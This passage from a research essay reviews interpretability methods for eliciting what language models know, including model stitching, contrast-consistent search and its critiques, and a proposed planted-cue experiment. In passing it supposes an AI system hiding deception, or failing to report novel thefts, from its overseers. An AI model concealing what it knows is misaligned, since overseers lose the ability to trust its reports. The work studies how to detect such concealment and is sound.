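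A stitch can succeed in these cases by moving groups of points. If the first network puts red pictures in one group and blue pictures in another, the stitch only has to move the red group to where the receiver classifies points as 0 and the blue group to where it classifies them as 1. It doesn't matter what the members of each group have in common. Adding noise to the random vectors made the groups overlap, and accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

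Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch worked well in the later layers. A successful stitch therefore doesn't establish which concepts in two networks correspond, since it could pair "honest" with "dishonest" if it were trained on labels that swapped them.

One possible objection is that most of these tests depart from the usual procedure, in which the stitch learns the task that the receiver already performs. The first experiment followed that procedure, but information about shape could have leaked through the stitch. The later ones ruled this out by changing the task. Together they are strong evidence that successful stitching shows only that one network's groups can be mapped onto another's. The low stitching penalties that Bansal and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that networks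 use the same features. Failure is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism and argues that ordinary stitching fails because it ignores which changes to an input leave each network's representation the same. It proposes a method that tests compatibility both forwards and backwards. The method can distinguish networks that rely on different cues, and it substantially reduces the stitch's tendency to exploit shortcuts.

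Scores that don't involve stitching can mislead in the same way. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports that high scores are easy to obtain between systems that classify objects differently. Similarities between the inputs can also make even untrained networks look alike, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a version of CKA that corrects for this. The correction would not remove the effect of a misleading cue that both networks had learned.

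### Replacing labels with a logical condition

The closest precedent for using agreement in place of labels comes from the search for truth inside language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. In particular, a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a direction with this property:

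1. Take a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's representation of both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself stops standing out.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the two representations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

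(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

The probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly.

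Burns and colleagues did use labels for a small part of the evaluation. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to make that choice, in principle, without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can satisfy the condition, so the condition doesn't single out truth. Suppose h is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the formula are then zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. In the vault example, "the footage looks convincing" satisfies the condition as well as "the diamond is in the vault" does.

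The theorem leaves open whether a linear probe can express such a property and whether training would find it. In one experiment to test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In many training runs, it instead identified the added word perfectly.

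In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative about the review. The probe learned Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, through earlier examples in which she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's answer about companies instead of the correct one, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

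Principal component analysis, which ignores logical consistency, made the same predictions as contrast-consistent search more often than two independent methods would. It also distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. The researchers report similar results for other language models. Two methods with different rationales, or several models, can therefore agree on the wrong feature because it was prominent in the prompts they all received.

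A stricter logical condition might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are consistent, they will satisfy the same conditions as the truth. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of these features to check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. They also acknowledge that their probe may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

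### Later attempts

Several later methods repair particular weaknesses. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to stop distracting features from dominating by grouping similar pairs of representations and adjusting each group separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces the training procedure with an equation that can be solved directly. Accuracy is similar, but the result no longer depends on the random starting point. As with sparse autoencoders, finding the same direction every time doesn't show that the direction is right.

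*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance at identifying which poems this person would prefer, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. The method can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but not one that only the researcher has in mind.

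*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods on harder data. One dataset contained political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. The exceptions used principal component analysis to find many directions in one model, then combined them.

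One method combines directions by consensus. Each direction votes on the label for every example, and the method reverses a direction's votes if they disagree with the running total on more than half of the examples. The votes come from directions within one model instead of from different models, but the method relies on agreement in much the same way. It helped with the political statements but not with a set of online comments, where the combined directions followed how toxic a comment was even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit.

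The methods were also overconfident, rating political opinions, which have no agreed answer, with about as much confidence as solutions to mathematics problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that in practice nobody would notice such failures, because people use these methods when they have no labels.

Labels can help, but only if they cover the right cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a game in which the model's instructions contain a secret bit. A probe recovered the bit perfectly when its training data included labelled examples of deception. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no such examples. The probe might also have read a stored copy of the instructions rather than something the model had worked out.

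### Planting a misleading cue

These studies suggest a direct test of whether agreement between models can replace labels. Suppose the concept is "round" and the misleading cue is colour. The test would have five steps:

1. Make two collections of pictures of round and square objects. In the first, colours are random. In the second, nearly all round objects are red and nearly all square ones are blue.
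2. Train a varied group of models to recognise round objects. A share f of them learn from the second collection and the rest from the first.
3. Give all the models the same unlabelled pictures, including some red squares and blue circles. Without using labels, find the direction that has a match in the most models.
4. Use the hidden labels to check whether this agreed direction tracks shape or colour.
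5. Repeat with different values of f, different designs and cues that are easier or harder to learn.

The key result would be the value of f at which the agreed direction switches from shape to colour. If every model represented only the property it needed, the switch would come at one half. But models often retain other properties. Let q be the share of models from the first collection that still represent colour, and r the share from the second that still represent shape. Then colour has a match in f + (1 − f)q of the models, and shape in (1 − f) + fr. The two are equal when

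f = (1 − q) / (2 − q − r)

If q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, then f = 0.2, so the agreed direction would track colour once more than a fifth of the models had learned from misleading pictures.

Such an imbalance is plausible. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on objects whose shape, colour and texture they controlled. Before training, a probe could read colour from the networks more easily than shape. After training on data where both features predicted the label perfectly, the probe could still read colour almost perfectly, but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. In other experiments, an easy but less reliable feature could suppress a harder, more reliable one. Easy features also produced more consistent representations across training runs, which would further favour them in any search for agreement.

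If the switch came only when nearly all the models had learned the cue, agreement would be a useful safeguard against errors that many models share. No design would help if every model had learned from misleading records (f = 1), as would probably happen with undetectable thefts.

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, although several groups have run parts of it. Smith and colleagues trained networks on different cues and compared them, but didn't search for a direction that a group of networks shared. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) plants visual cues and varies how reliably they predict the label early in training, to study when a network comes to depend on a cue. Knowing this would help in designing step 2. The remaining step, varying the share of models that learned the cue, needs only small networks and artificial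 pictures.

### Changing the variable and watching the behaviour

A researcher has to intervene on a model to check whether it uses a variable, because similarity scores can't show this. One way is to run the model on one input, replace the variable's value with its value from a different input, and see how the output changes.

The choice of the second input matters. Suppose a network from the planted-cue test is looking at a blue square, and the researcher inserts the candidate variable's value from a red circle. The network now answers "round". This shows that the variable affects the answer, but not whether it stands for shape or colour, since the two pictures differ in both. Taking the value from a red square would settle the question. If the answer still changes to "round", the variable carries colour.

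A red square is easy to draw. The corresponding input for the vault is footage that appears to show the diamond after it has been stolen. Researchers could stage some of these thefts, and would then know that the diamond was gone. But they couldn't stage thefts that use methods they haven't thought of, and those are the thefts they most need the AI system to report.

Intervention would also strengthen tests of agreement. A version of Li's removal test that compared different models could exclude matching directions that only one of them uses. But replacing one variable can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so a change in its output may reflect damage rather than the variable's meaning.

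Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the variable represents what people mean by the word. A variable for "people would call this statement honest" could match across language models and affect their descriptions of a speaker just as a variable for "honest" would. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs statements that are known to be lies but that people would call honest.
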